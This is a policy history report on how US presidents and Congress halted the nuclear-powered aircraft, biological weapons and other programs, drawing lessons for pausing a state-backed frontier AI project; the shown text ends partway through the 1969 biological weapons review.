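# How governments have halted their own advanced technology programs, and what this implies for pausing a state-backed AI project

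## What it takes to halt a government technology program

Governments sometimes halt advanced technology programs that they have funded for years. In the United States, presidents ended the nuclear-powered aircraft program in 1961 and the offensive biological weapons program in 1969. Congress ended the supersonic airliner program in 1971 and, in 1993, the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator then under construction in Texas. Such decisions may result from budget pressure, findings about the technology, or the will of whoever holds office.

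| Program | Years | Approximate money spent | Who decided | Foreign counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | 1946–1961 | $1 billion | President Kennedy, through a budget request | Soviet work on a nuclear aircraft |
| Offensive biological weapons | 1942–1969 | Hundreds of millions of dollars | President Nixon, by directive | Soviet biological weapons program |
| Supersonic transport | 1963–1971 | $1 billion | Congress, by refusing further money | Concorde (Britain and France); Tupolev Tu-144 (Soviet Union) |
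| Superconducting Super Collider | 1987–1993 | $2 billion | Congress, by withdrawing money | Large Hadron Collider, then a plan at CERN, the European physics laboratory |

The sums are in dollars of the time. The aircraft figure is the most reliable, because Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), reviewed the program afterwards and counted about $1,040 million by mid-1961. Starting dates are less certain. The Army took on large-scale biological research in 1942, according to the National Academies' *Toxicologic Assessment of the Army's Zinc Cadmium Sulfide Dispersion Tests* (1997), while *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts 25 years of effort before the program ended.

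### What counts as a halt

A halt is any government decision that stops work on a program already under way, temporarily or permanently. Refusing to start a program is not a halt, nor is a cut that leaves the engineers at work. Kennedy's message to Congress on the defense budget of March 28, 1961, included both a halt and a cut. He proposed a halt to the nuclear aircraft program, ending development of its engines and airframe. He proposed only a cut to the B-70, a bomber meant to fly at three times the speed of sound. He took $138 million out of the coming year's request and reduced the plan to a small number of prototypes, but still asked for $220 million to keep open the option of building the bomber later.

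A cancellation is a halt meant to be permanent, usually made by ending a program's funding. A pause is meant to be temporary, and work can resume after a review or once the program has met stated conditions. A renunciation is a public commitment to give up a whole category of technology. Nixon made one on November 25, 1969, when he said the United States would "renounce the use of any form of deadly biological weapons" (quoted in Issues in Science and Technology). Over the next three years, the country destroyed its stockpile. A later president can revive a cancelled program by persuading Congress to fund it, but reviving a renounced one would also mean breaking a public promise.

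None of these words specifies how much work stops. Kennedy wanted the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge of nuclear energy, to continue research on high-temperature materials and high-performance reactors, some of it at the same plants and by the same scientific teams. Nixon's decision allowed research on defenses against biological attack. The work that continues may matter a good deal to anyone who hopes that a halt will remove a danger.

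### Who can stop a US federal program

A federal program normally needs two kinds of law. An authorization creates the program, or the agency that runs it, and sets out what it may do, but provides no money. An appropriation allows the agency to sign contracts and make payments for a stated purpose, usually for a single fiscal year. Under the Constitution, no money can leave the Treasury without an appropriation. *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* (Saturno, 2023) explains that Congress need not appropriate anything for a program it has authorized. Congress can therefore stop a program by not funding it, without repealing the law that authorized it.

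Annual funding decisions give a program's opponents less of an advantage than it might seem, even though opponents have to win only once. When Congress misses its appropriations deadline, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that typically funds existing activities at a rate based on the previous year's and often forbids new ones, so delay protects programs that are already running. Individual programs are also hard to single out, because most appropriation accounts cover many projects and Congress more often specifies the amount for each in committee reports than in the law itself.

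A president can either order a department to stop a program or leave the program out of the budget he sends to Congress each year. Kennedy's message includes examples of both. He had "directed the cancellation" of the Eagle, a Navy missile that no longer had an aircraft to carry it, and he proposed to terminate development of the nuclear aircraft. A proposal is weaker than an order because the president's budget is only a request, and Congress may put the money back. That happened with the V-22, a military aircraft that the Defense Department wanted to drop in favor of helicopters. According to *Key ICA Concepts* (2025), a guide from the Washington watchdog group CREW, the president repeatedly proposed to cancel or transfer the V-22's money, Congress declined, and the department kept withholding it anyway. CREW classes the withholding as unauthorized because the department was substituting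 its own policy for the one Congress had chosen.

Departments can also stop work more quietly by moving its funding elsewhere. An agency may generally shift money between activities within one account (called reprogramming), though it often has to notify congressional committees. Transferring money between accounts requires specific permission in law.

The rules on withholding money that Congress has already provided changed between the second pair of cases. Before 1974, Saturno notes, no statute explicitly limited how long a president could withhold appropriated funds, and Kennedy and Nixon both decided under those looser rules. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 allows two kinds of withholding. A deferral delays spending, but not past the end of the fiscal year. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* lists the permitted grounds: contingencies, savings from greater efficiency or changed requirements,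 and whatever another law specifically allows. A president therefore cannot defer spending because he disagrees with the program. A rescission is permanent. A president may propose one for policy reasons and withhold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session, but he must release it unless Congress passes a bill approving the rescission in that time.

Under the Impoundment Control Act, a deferral is poorly suited to a pause of any length, even though it resembles a pause as a rescission resembles a cancellation. A president who wanted to stop a funded program for a safety review would probably have to present the review as a contingency and finish it before the fiscal year ended. Otherwise he would need Congress's approval, or would have to argue that the wait was an ordinary "programmatic delay", which the Act does not cover. GAO has ruled on several such claims, including one about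 the 2021 pause in building barriers on the US border.

The limits of the Act are now in dispute. In a "pocket rescission", a president proposes a rescission so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are up. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025), GAO reads the Act as requiring release while agencies can still use the money, whereas the White House budget office argues that Congress expressly barred deferrals from crossing the year's end but wrote no such bar for rescissions. Freking (2026), in *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*, reports that the Supreme Court declined to block President Trump's first pocket rescission, of $4.9 billion in foreign aid in 2025, and gave heavy weight to his authority over foreign affairs. In September 2026 he tried another, on more than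 $800 million of domestic spending. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) concluded that he may not hold that money past the end of the fiscal year, and eight states have sued for its release, according to States United's *Sharing the Facts About Last-Minute Funding Cuts*. If the courts accept the 2026 withholding, a president could stop a domestic program by proposing to rescind its money in September, at least until Congress voted it new money.

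### Sunk cost and constituency

Sunk cost is money already spent, which a halt cannot recover, so strictly it should not count in the decision. By Kennedy's account, the nuclear aircraft had taken nearly fifteen years and about $1 billion, would need at least another $1 billion to reach a first experimental flight, and had only a remote chance of becoming militarily useful. The choice in 1961 was whether that chance was worth the further spending, and Kennedy concluded that the country should "cut our losses".

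Past spending is a good reason to continue a program only when it has lowered the cost of finishing. People often treat the amount spent as a reason in itself not to stop, and the two arguments are easy to confuse. Suppose a project costs $10 billion in total and will yield benefits worth $6 billion. The government shouldn't start it. But once the government has spent $7 billion, finishing is the better choice, because another $3 billion buys the whole $6 billion of benefits. A halt late in a program's life is therefore more puzzling than an early one, unless the remaining cost has grown or the expected benefits have shrunk.

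A program also gains defenders among the agencies, firms, workers and legislators that benefit from it. Kennedy expected resistance from every critic with a stake in a branch of the service, a plant or a community. Time's *Grounded by the Budget* reported that several makers of airframes, engines and electronics protested loudly when he moved to cancel the nuclear aircraft. Such groups tend to have more influence than their size would predict, because each of them could lose a great deal from a halt, while each taxpayer would save very little.

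### Budget, evidence and leadership

To explain a halt, we have to identify what overcame these defenses. Three possible causes are budget, evidence and leadership. Budget means financial pressure, either from rising cost estimates for the program itself or from a squeeze on public spending generally. Evidence means findings about usefulness or harm, such as a failed test or a study showing that a weapon would do little for the side that held it. Leadership means a decision by someone with the power to make it.

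The reasons for halting a program are hard to separate. Kennedy wanted to cut programs in which "a very dim promise no longer justifies a very large cost", a test that depends on both evidence and budget. With a brighter promise, the same cost might have been tolerable. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas, collects dozens of technologies that states delayed or abandoned, from weather weapons to most of the 31 to 38 or so nuclear weapons programs that governments considered or undertook. Maas warns that later observers easily misread such cases by assuming that the technology could never have worked, and that the state would have raced for it otherwise. That is right in some cases, but in others the state seems to have held back because of risk, treaty commitments or public pressure.

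Three tests help to separate the causes.

1. **Was it present earlier without producing a halt?** If so, it cannot explain the timing by itself. GAO's *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963) found that the aircraft had to compete with other defense programs, and that its aims changed frequently. A program can live with competition of that kind for a long time.
2. **What changed just before the decision?** A new president, a new estimate or a new study is a natural suspect. The danger is in crediting the last event with what slower ones had prepared.
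3. **Would the halt probably have happened without it?** This test matters most and gives the least certain answers, since nobody can rerun 1961. The best available stand-in is a similar program that came under similar pressure and survived.

To judge whether budget pressure halted a program, we need to know whether the program had already survived overruns and years of tight funding, whether cost estimates or deficits jumped shortly before the end, and whether a government with more money would have continued it. To judge the role of evidence, we need to know whether officials had long heard and tolerated the same doubts, whether they received a new result, and whether favorable findings would have saved the program.

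Leadership needs a stricter test, because someone always signs the order or casts the vote. It counts as a cause only if another person in the same office, facing the same costs and findings, would probably have let the program continue. The evidence is stronger if predecessors with the same powers left the program alone, and if the halt came just after a new leader took office or the existing one changed their mind.

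These tests can miss real causes. If two causes were each sufficient to halt a program, removing either one alone would not have prevented the halt, so the third test wrongly rules out both. A factor that fails the first test may also have been necessary all along, just as a fire needs dry wood as well as a spark.

### Foreign counterparts and foreign rivals

All four programs had a foreign counterpart, meaning a program in another country pursuing the same technology. A counterpart is a foreign rival only if its progress makes a halt look unacceptable to the people deciding. That depends on what they believe about it, so the same program can be a rival one year and stop being one later. Aviation Week (1963) reported that foreign competition was speeding up American work on a supersonic transport. Congress ended that work eight years later, after both Concorde and the Tu-144 had flown.

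The distinction can become circular. If a rival is defined as whatever makes a halt unacceptable, then any program that was halted had no rival by definition, and the claim that rivalry prevents halts can never be proven wrong. Researchers can avoid this by first examining what officials said and knew about the foreign program before they decided, and only then looking at the decision.

A counterpart may not become a rival if a government has a substitute, another technology that already does the job the program was meant to do. Kennedy made a similar argument about the B-70, saying that by the time the bomber was available in numbers, the country expected to have many tested intercontinental missiles. A government that can already deliver its bombs by missile has less to fear from a foreign bomber project.

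The question of what it takes to halt a government program now arises for state-backed AI projects, which are efforts to build frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) funded or directed by one government or several jointly. Maas asks whether states could slow or halt advanced AI until there is overwhelming evidence that it can be kept under control, and he notes the common reply that military and economic competition rules this out. But four American programs stopped while foreign counterparts existed, so anyone who gives that reply needs at least to explain when competition prevents a government from stopping and when it does not.

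## The nuclear-powered aircraft, ended by Kennedy in 1961

The Air Force began studying nuclear-powered flight in 1946 because fuel limited how far any bomber could go. A reactor uses so little uranium that a nuclear-powered aircraft could, in principle, stay up until its crew was exhausted. In 1955 the Air Force asked for a bomber that could take off from deep inside the United States, fly a roundabout route to any target in the world and return to the same base.

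The Atomic Energy Commission paid for the reactor and its shielding, and the Air Force paid for the airframe and the rest of the engine. The Navy, which wanted a nuclear seaplane, paid for a few studies. Of GAO's total, about $518 million came from the Air Force, $508 million from the Commission and $14 million from the Navy.

### How a reactor can drive a jet engine

An ordinary jet engine compresses air, heats it by burning fuel, and lets it expand through a turbine and out of a nozzle. A nuclear jet heats the air with a reactor instead. General Electric (GE) worked on the direct cycle, in which the air flows through the reactor core and picks up heat from the fuel elements. Pratt & Whitney worked on the indirect cycle, in which liquid metal carries heat from the core to radiators inside the engine, usually through a second loop of liquid metal.

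The direct cycle was simpler, but it needed a large surface to pass heat to the air, so its core was large and required a heavy shield. Liquid metal carries heat much better, so an indirect-cycle core could be smaller and its shield lighter. But when the Commission compared the two in November 1959, nobody had used the intended coolant in a reactor, the alloy meant to contain it was still under development, and Pratt & Whitney had never built a reactor. GE's direct-cycle engine was expected to fly sooner and got most of the money. GAO put operating costs at $468 million for the direct cycle and $209 million for the indirect.

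Weight was a problem for both. Andrew Kalitinsky, head of the nuclear department at the aircraft maker Convair, explains in *Details on the NX2* that putting enough shielding around the reactor to stop nearly all its radiation would have made the airplane much heavier for the same thrust. Designers instead divided the shielding between the reactor and the crew compartment. Every cubic foot of cabin then required 50 to 500 pounds of shielding, and the rest of the aircraft had to withstand the radiation. A secret Air Force progress film covering 1956 to 1958, transcribed in *Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion* (Touran, 2025), reports that radiation caused failures in 46 percent of the aircraft systems that Convair ran beside a reactor.

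Heat was the other limit. Hotter air leaving the reactor produced more thrust, but fuel elements and structural metals weaken as they get hotter. GE expected its engine to produce about 26,000 pounds of thrust with air entering the turbine at 1,500°F, and about 42,000 pounds in a version running at 1,700°F. The hotter version needed fuel elements that GE was still developing. Much of the argument over the aircraft's military value depended on whether engineers could find materials that would allow gains of this size.

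### What the engineers achieved

GE tested its reactors in the Idaho desert. Around the start of 1956 it ran a turbojet on reactor heat alone, which nobody had done before, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Triumph of Political Gravity over Nuclear Flight* (2024). The apparatus was far from ready to fly. It weighed eighty tons, and a shielded locomotive hauled it to the test pad. It also gave off more gamma radiation than expected, which suggested that it would need an even heavier shield.

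A later reactor had the horizontal layout of an aircraft engine and drove two turbojets. In November 1958 a false power reading led the core to overheat and fuel to melt, but after repairs the reactor ran at full power almost continuously for 126 hours (Stoffel 2000, *Dreams of Nuclear Flight*). In December 1960 it started the turbojets without chemical fuel.

Convair put a one-megawatt reactor aboard a modified B-36 bomber and made 47 flights, the last in March 1957. Engineers ran the reactor in the air to measure radiation and test the divided shield, but the engines burned ordinary fuel throughout. No American aircraft flew on nuclear power, and the contractors never built a prototype.

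The program had also lost its expected test site. In December 1957 a committee on hazards advised against peacetime nuclear flights over the continental United States if a crash could release much radioactive material. A year later the Atomic Energy Commissioners unanimously refused to allow test flights from Idaho, where builders were finishing an $8 million hangar for the aircraft. The Commission took another nine months to tell the Pentagon. When GAO checked in October 1962, the hangar had been used only for some incidental storage.

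### Halts that did not last

The program had a largely accurate early forecast. In 1948 a group of experts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the Lexington Project, reviewed the idea for the Commission. They thought nuclear flight was probably achievable, but that it would take about fifteen years and cost at least $1 billion. They also warned that guided missiles might make the bomber obsolete by then, and that a crash would make the site uninhabitable. Thirteen years later, the program had spent $1 billion without flying a nuclear-powered aircraft, and missiles were entering service.

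In 1948, the Air Force quoted the report's sentence about a strong probability of success, while scientists and budget officials quoted its warnings. Idaho National Laboratory describes a decade in which the two sides took turns prevailing in Washington, and GAO counted eight aims for the program in nine years.

| Period | Aim | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| April 1952 – May 1953 | Flight in a modified B-36 by late 1956 | A National Security Council decision and budget cuts |
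| May 1953 – November 1954 | Research on reactors and components | A renewed Air Force call for a nuclear bomber |
| November 1954 – December 1956 | A bomber capable of a supersonic dash to its target | Poor predicted performance, and cost |
| January – March 1957 | Engine development, with no flight planned | New flight dates from the Air Force |
| April 1957 – February 1958 | Engine development leading to flight | Eisenhower's refusal of an early flight |
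| March – October 1958 | A militarily useful subsonic aircraft | A more specific Air Force mission |
| October 1958 – July 1959 | An aircraft that would patrol for long periods and launch missiles | A Pentagon order to return to research |
| July 1959 – March 1961 | High-performance reactors | Kennedy's decision |

The 1953 cutback came closest to cancellation. That March, a panel of Air Force advisers recommended halving the program because the technology was not advanced enough to justify the effort. In April, the National Security Council, which advises the president on defense and foreign policy, decided to eliminate it as unnecessary for national security. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had declared in 1951 that the military needed a nuclear aircraft engine, and they had not withdrawn that statement. The Air Force kept its contractors at work with money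 left over from earlier years.

According to Waid, in *History in Two*, Charles Wilson, Eisenhower's first secretary of defense, thought demonstration flights worthless unless the aircraft was the prototype of an actual weapon. So the Air Force came up with a weapon, and the program was an urgent bomber project nineteen months after the Council had voted to eliminate it.

The bomber program lasted two years. As GE and Convair worked out the details, the aircraft became heavier and its supersonic dash shorter than the Air Force wanted. GE also estimated that developing the engines and delivering enough for the first 30 aircraft would cost about $2.5 billion. The administration cancelled the bomber in December 1956, after Eisenhower had met defense and budget officials, but kept the engine program. The official complaint was that the reactor was not good enough yet, which was as much a reason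 to expand reactor research as to cut it.

In February 1958, Eisenhower turned down an early demonstration flight because it would divert effort from a useful military aircraft. In July 1959, Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, postponed all flight plans until one of the advanced engines had proved feasible and potentially useful. Both decisions had the same weakness, which was that they left thousands of engineers employed on a program that no longer had a deadline. Returning to research probably kept the program alive, although it looked like a defeat for the aircraft's supporters.

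When rumors of the 1953 cuts to the aircraft program reached Idaho, where the Commission was becoming the largest employer, local leaders concluded that they needed someone on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw the Commission. Idaho senator Henry Dworshak later got a seat. By 1961 the main contractors had more than 7,000 people working on the program, from Connecticut to Texas.

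### Fourteen reviews

GAO found at least fourteen reviews of the program between 1955 and mid-1960, seven by Air Force groups, six by Defense Department groups and one by the Commission's advisers. Most were quick. One panel assigned to judge the whole program spent a day at each of four contractors and five days in meetings in Washington. Each new group also had to learn the subject again. GAO compared the membership of five panels and found that only one of their 28 members had served on more than one.

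Even so, the panels largely agreed, and their advice gave officials good reason to lower their aims but not to end the program. Two panels concluded in 1957 that existing technology could not produce the bomber the Air Force had specified, and another thought it very unwise to count on having one by any particular date. None recommended stopping. One asked for four or five years of stability with the emphasis on reactors, another for a flight in a test aircraft, and the third for a slower subsonic design.

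The 1952 plan put the first flight in 1956, the 1955 plan in 1960, the 1957 plan in 1963 or 1964, and the 1960 plan in 1965, so it was always at least four years away. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission blamed the constant changes of direction, each of which had pushed the date back. York, writing the same month, blamed the hurry to fly. He thought the program had spent most of its money on shortcuts and very little on a reactor that could perform well, and was still at least four years from an engine that "can just barely fly". Both may have been right, since the pressure to fly early produced weak designs, officials rejected them, and each rejection caused another change of direction.

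### Sputnik and the Soviet bomber

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. Later that month a subcommittee of the Joint Committee wrote to Eisenhower that recent events, including the launch, had made the long-standing need for nuclear aircraft more urgent. The subcommittee also complained that the officials in charge lacked initiative and had set no target dates. In December the Air Force proposed to put a nuclear engine in a large jet and fly it early, and the Navy proposed to put one in a British flying boat.

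James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, had a panel of scientists study the question. In late February 1958 they reported that the Air Force's target of January 1962 for a first flight was very doubtful, and they advised against both plans. Eisenhower took their advice but let the program continue at about $150 million a year.

Sputnik was an awkward argument for a bomber because the rocket that launched it was a version of a Soviet intercontinental missile. The launch that alarmed the subcommittee was also evidence that long-range missiles would work.

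A more direct argument came in December 1958, when Aviation Week wrongly reported that the Soviet Union was already flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber. The aircraft behind the story seems to have been the M-50, a large jet that burned ordinary fuel. The idea still caught on, and the toy company Aurora sold a plastic kit of a Russian nuclear bomber that Smithsonian magazine's *The World Wasn’t Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025) describes as nonexistent. Soviet engineers had a nuclear aircraft program, but it got about as far as the American one. In 1961 they began flying a reactor in a modified Tu-95 bomber with conventional engines.

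American officials had reason to doubt the story at the time. Early in 1958 GE's engineers had studied a nuclear jet engine proposed in a Soviet book. They judged the figures realistic and consistent but found no evidence that anyone was building the engine. Eisenhower told reporters in December that he had no reliable evidence of a Soviet nuclear aircraft in flight.

Two months after the Aviation Week story, the Joint Committee said publicly that it was gravely concerned about national security and the world's confidence in American science. It called the program's yearly budget a holding operation for officials who were avoiding hard decisions. York dropped the flight plans anyway five months later. In this report's terms, the Soviet program was a foreign counterpart throughout, and the committee tried to have it treated as a foreign rival. The officials who made the decisions in 1958 and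 1959, who had access to the intelligence, did not see it as a rival.

### Kennedy's decision

Eisenhower's last budget, sent to Congress in January 1961, cut the program's money by about half and provided for work on only one of the two engines, without specifying which. Kennedy took office the same month and told his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, to reappraise all of American defense strategy. By March 28 Kennedy wanted to give up both engines, which he called a "clean-cut decision".

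Kennedy cited the program's poor prospects and the cost of continuing it, but defense money was not tight overall. Aviation Week (1961) reported that the total defense request rose by $1.954 billion. Ending the aircraft program would save an additional $35 million in the coming year, less than two percent of that increase. Kennedy rejected "arbitrary budget ceilings" in his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961) and promised to spend what the country's security required.

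It is hard to separate McNamara's part from Kennedy's. Time's *Defense* presented the message as a joint "Kennedy-McNamara blueprint for action", while Kennedy wrote that he had reviewed the reappraisal himself and had delegated none of his responsibility for the decisions. The technical advice is easier to trace. At least a year before the cancellation, York had set up a standing review group, most of whose members had followed the program for years. A deputy secretary of defense later told GAO that the group's reports had played an important part in the decision. York, who had dropped the flight plans in 1959, stayed at the Pentagon under Kennedy until April 1961.

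Missiles dominate the rest of Kennedy's message, though his paragraph on the aircraft does not mention them. He asked for ten more submarines to carry the Polaris missile, for a total of 29, and wanted to double production capacity for the Minuteman missile, which the Air Force would launch from protected sites on land. He asked for no new B-52 or B-58 bombers. The existing ones were the "chief hope for deterring attack" only until the missile force was complete.

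A submarine that could hide for long periods with its missiles was already a good substitute for an aircraft meant to patrol for days, also carrying missiles. Kennedy also wanted the capacity to keep an eighth of the heavy bombers in the air at any time, and more money for Skybolt, a missile with a range of 1,000 miles that a B-52 could launch in flight. Bombers on airborne alert with Skybolt would do much of what the Air Force had wanted from the nuclear aircraft in 1958, and the Air Force already had the bombers. Kennedy did not make this comparison, but it helps explain why he could give up the aircraft and rely on missiles to guard against the "great uncertainties" he saw in what other countries might develop.

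On March 30, two days after the message, the Commission told GE and Pratt & Whitney that it was ending the program, and the Air Force ordered termination notices for its own contracts. The new fiscal year was three months away, so if Congress had wanted the aircraft, it would have had to restart the work as well as fund it.

Robert Smylie, Idaho's governor, wrote to Kennedy the day after the message, according to the notes in Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*. The region kept some of the work. The research Kennedy wanted the Commission to continue got about $20 million the following year, two-thirds of it for a Pratt & Whitney reactor experiment.

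### General Electric's objection

GE disputed Kennedy's claims that a useful aircraft was remote and that a first flight would cost another $1 billion, according to a newspaper report of April 1, 1961, reprinted in L.A. Daily Mirror's *Kennedy Kills Project to Build Atomic Airplane* (2011). In January the head of GE's nuclear aircraft department had told engineers that the engine would be ready whenever an airframe was. In its newsletter of March 31, the department said GE could make a first experimental flight in 1963, which would have matched the Lexington forecast.

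In a later review quoted by Stoffel, GE concluded that the government had stopped the program mainly because it saw no specific military requirement for a long-endurance subsonic aircraft. On this view, the government ended the program even though the engineers had succeeded.

Some of the expert reviews support GE. In 1959 the Commission's advisers judged that reactor technology was good enough to fly an experimental aircraft with a direct-cycle engine. Around January 1960 a Defense Department group reported that neither engine had a fundamental limit that would rule out success. The program did lack a military requirement. In June 1959 the Joint Chiefs saw considerable military potential in nuclear aircraft but could not state a requirement for one or say which weapon it would serve.

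GE's argument wrongly separates the requirement from the performance. In 1955 the Air Force had a definite requirement for a bomber with a supersonic dash. It dropped that requirement because the reactor, the shield and the available materials could not meet it. The later, slower aircraft was closer to what GE could build, but it offered less advantage over a conventional one. A deputy secretary of defense told Congress in July 1959 that nuclear aircraft offered no substantial improvement over aircraft that burned chemical fuel. By November 1960 the Air Force had replaced its formal requirements with a plan for a test aircraft, partly to find out which missions nuclear power might suit.

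GE was right that no test had shown nuclear flight to be impossible, and that the immediate problem was the lack of a mission. But the aircraft lacked a mission largely because of the engine's limits. Long after leaving office, Wilson said that "it still would have been a bum airplane" even if everything had worked perfectly.

### Which cause ended the program

Most of the evidence against the aircraft had existed for years without producing a halt, so it doesn't by itself explain why Kennedy ended the program in 1961. Experts had warned in 1948 about crashes and about competition from missiles, and in 1957 about the bomber's performance. The newest test results were favorable, since GE's reactor had started its engines unaided only three months before Kennedy acted. But the evidence about missiles, the aircraft's substitute, had changed. Missiles were a forecast in 1948 and still in development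 in 1953. By March 1961, Kennedy could cite a "high degree of success" in building and operating Polaris, and successful tests of Minuteman.

Budget pressure alone does not explain why the program ended in 1961 either. It contributed to the cuts of 1953, 1956 and 1958, but the program survived them all, and defense spending was rising in 1961. The cost of continuing still mattered, because Kennedy weighed it against the aircraft's dim prospects, and it was about to become harder to avoid. York planned to choose between the two engines by 1962. He had told the Commission that continuing after that would mean building a test aircraft and finding a base for it, so cutting the program back to research again would no longer have been enough.

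The argument that leadership mattered rests on the second test. Eisenhower had the same powers as Kennedy and nearly the same findings, but he kept the program going at half its size. Kennedy ended it two months later, ten weeks into his presidency.

Without Kennedy, the program would probably have survived for a while, with work on only one engine design. Missiles alone did not force a complete halt, since Kennedy made much the same argument about the B-70 bomber and still kept its prototypes. But any president would have faced the cost of a test aircraft within a year or two, with more missiles in service each month and still no agreed mission for the aircraft. Kennedy's arrival best explains why the program ended in March 1961, while the missiles and the doubts about the aircraft's purpose better explain why no one revived it as they had after 1953.

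## Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

The biological weapons program cost less than the nuclear aircraft and achieved more. By 1969 the Army had tested its weapons and had a small stockpile and a plant that could make more. Issues in Science and Technology describes the program as having only just reached fruition when President Nixon ended it, so engineering failure cannot explain the decision. Public anger about accidents doesn't fully explain it either, because the worst accidents involved chemical weapons, which Nixon kept.

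### A small program that few people had reviewed

The Army set up its biological research headquarters at Camp Detrick, Maryland, during the Second World War. Much of the wartime effort responded to a perceived German threat, although Japan had a far more active program, according to an Army textbook chapter, *The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs*. In 1942 Roosevelt and Churchill limited the use of biological weapons to retaliation. Eisenhower later loosened U.S. policy so that commanders could consider using chemical or biological weapons in a general war if the president approved (Mauroni, *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, 2014).

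By 1969 the program had laboratories at Fort Detrick and a production plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Nixon that agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year. About four-fifths of the program was research, development and testing, and he described the stocks in pounds rather than tons. Fort Detrick had contracts with universities and companies, but none of these contractors seems to have depended on biological weapons the way General Electric's nuclear department had depended on the nuclear-powered aircraft. The people with a stake in the program were mostly in the military.

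For years officials rarely had to defend the program. Wheeler said the National Security Council had last considered the subject under Eisenhower. Under President Johnson, officials at the Pentagon, the State Department and the arms control agency exchanged memoranda about the policy. In 1967 thousands of scientists petitioned against chemical and biological weapons, but the program continued. In the autumn of 1969 the National Security Council's staff concluded that the country had no "comprehensive or coherent national policy" from which anyone could work out what the program was supposed to do.

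### Accidents with chemical weapons

In March 1968 nerve gas drifted from an Army test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and about 6,000 sheep died on the surrounding range. The following year the Army planned to send some 809 railcars of obsolete poison gas across the country and dump it in the Atlantic. Critics in Congress stopped the shipment until the government had studied other ways to destroy the gas. According to Time's *The Dilemma of Chemical Warfare*, they also asked why a country with nuclear weapons needed chemical and biological ones.

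In July 1969 nerve gas leaked at an American depot on Okinawa, a Japanese island that the United States still governed, and exposed about two dozen Americans. Japan was negotiating for the island's return at the time, and the leak revealed that the United States had been keeping chemical weapons there.

The Vietnam War added to the criticism because American forces were using tear gas against enemy troops and herbicides against forests and crops. The 1925 Geneva Protocol forbids first use of poison gas and biological weapons in war, but the United States had never ratified it, and the Pentagon maintained that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides. A New York Times editorial of April 7, 1969, excerpted in the chronology CBW Events, argued that American practice violated the spirit of the treaty, if not its letter. The newspaper wanted the new administration to explain its policy and Congress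 to start reviewing the program.

That summer the Senate voted 91 to 0 for some public control over the transport, storage and testing of these weapons, according to a Kirkus Reviews (1969) review of a book by Richard McCarthy, a New York congressman who had campaigned against the weapons. The resulting law dates from November 19, 1969. As amended a year later, it restricted the transport, open-air testing, procurement and disposal of lethal chemical agents and all biological warfare agents, according to the government's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970).

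Britain proposed a treaty banning only biological weapons and presented a revised draft in Geneva on August 26. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together. Few governments supported the British draft, mainly because it separated the two.

Most of this pressure concerned nerve gas, tear gas and herbicides. The biological program had caused no comparable scandal, but officials, journalists and critics referred to "CBW", chemical and biological warfare, as if it were one thing.

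### Laird's review

Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense and a former congressman, expected growing criticism of the chemical and biological programs in Congress. On April 30, 1969, he asked Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, for an immediate study of them. According to Wampler's *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001), Kissinger's staff was equally convinced of the need. On May 28, Kissinger ordered the study in National Security Study Memorandum 59. The agencies were to examine the foreign threat, the usefulness of the weapons, the plans for using them, the aims of research, and whether to ratify the Geneva Protocol. A group chaired by Ronald Spiers of the State Department would combine their answers.

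The president's science advisers finished first, recommending that summer that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it, destroy its stocks and build no new ones. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed this advice in a memorandum to Kissinger on October 22. He also wanted wide publicity for any decision to end the program, because years of inconsistent policy had left the public skeptical.

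The Pentagon was slower. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* records in its document summaries that Laird wanted all the interested parts of the Defense Department to contribute, and wanted his staff to consult him as they drafted. By September Spiers was writing to Kissinger about the delay, and Kissinger moved the deadline to October 5. The Pentagon could not agree on a position and produced two contradictory papers. By November it was clear that the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep a full biological capability, while Laird wanted defensive research only.

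Laird had already halted the production of biological weapons on his own authority on August 15, while the review was still running. This pause was easy to reverse because the plant at Pine Bluff remained in place, and Wheeler said in November that it could go into production within 30 days. If the government closed the plant, reactivating it would take two to three years. The pause seems to have exempted research supplies, since the Joint Chiefs' representative said in October that Pine Bluff was spending about $5 million a year on making agents for research.

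Even so, the pause probably weakened the Joint Chiefs' position, because they could no longer ask Nixon simply to leave a running production program alone. When Wheeler made their case in November, he asked to keep the stockpile and the option of producing more if needed.

On October 30 Kissinger chaired a meeting of the Review Group, a committee one level below the cabinet. Spiers's group had divided the subject into eleven issues, which Kissinger had regrouped under three headings: biological weapons, chemical weapons, and the Geneva Protocol with its implications for tear gas and herbicides. This allowed Nixon to give up biological weapons without deciding anything about nerve gas.

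Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Joint Chiefs, found no support, according to the National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969). He argued that incapacitating weapons might help in seizing an island. Spiers could imagine using biological weapons first in some circumstances, but thought the United States would then be using nuclear weapons as well. Kissinger asked why it would need biological weapons in that case. Vannoy said the answer depended on how much destruction the country wanted.

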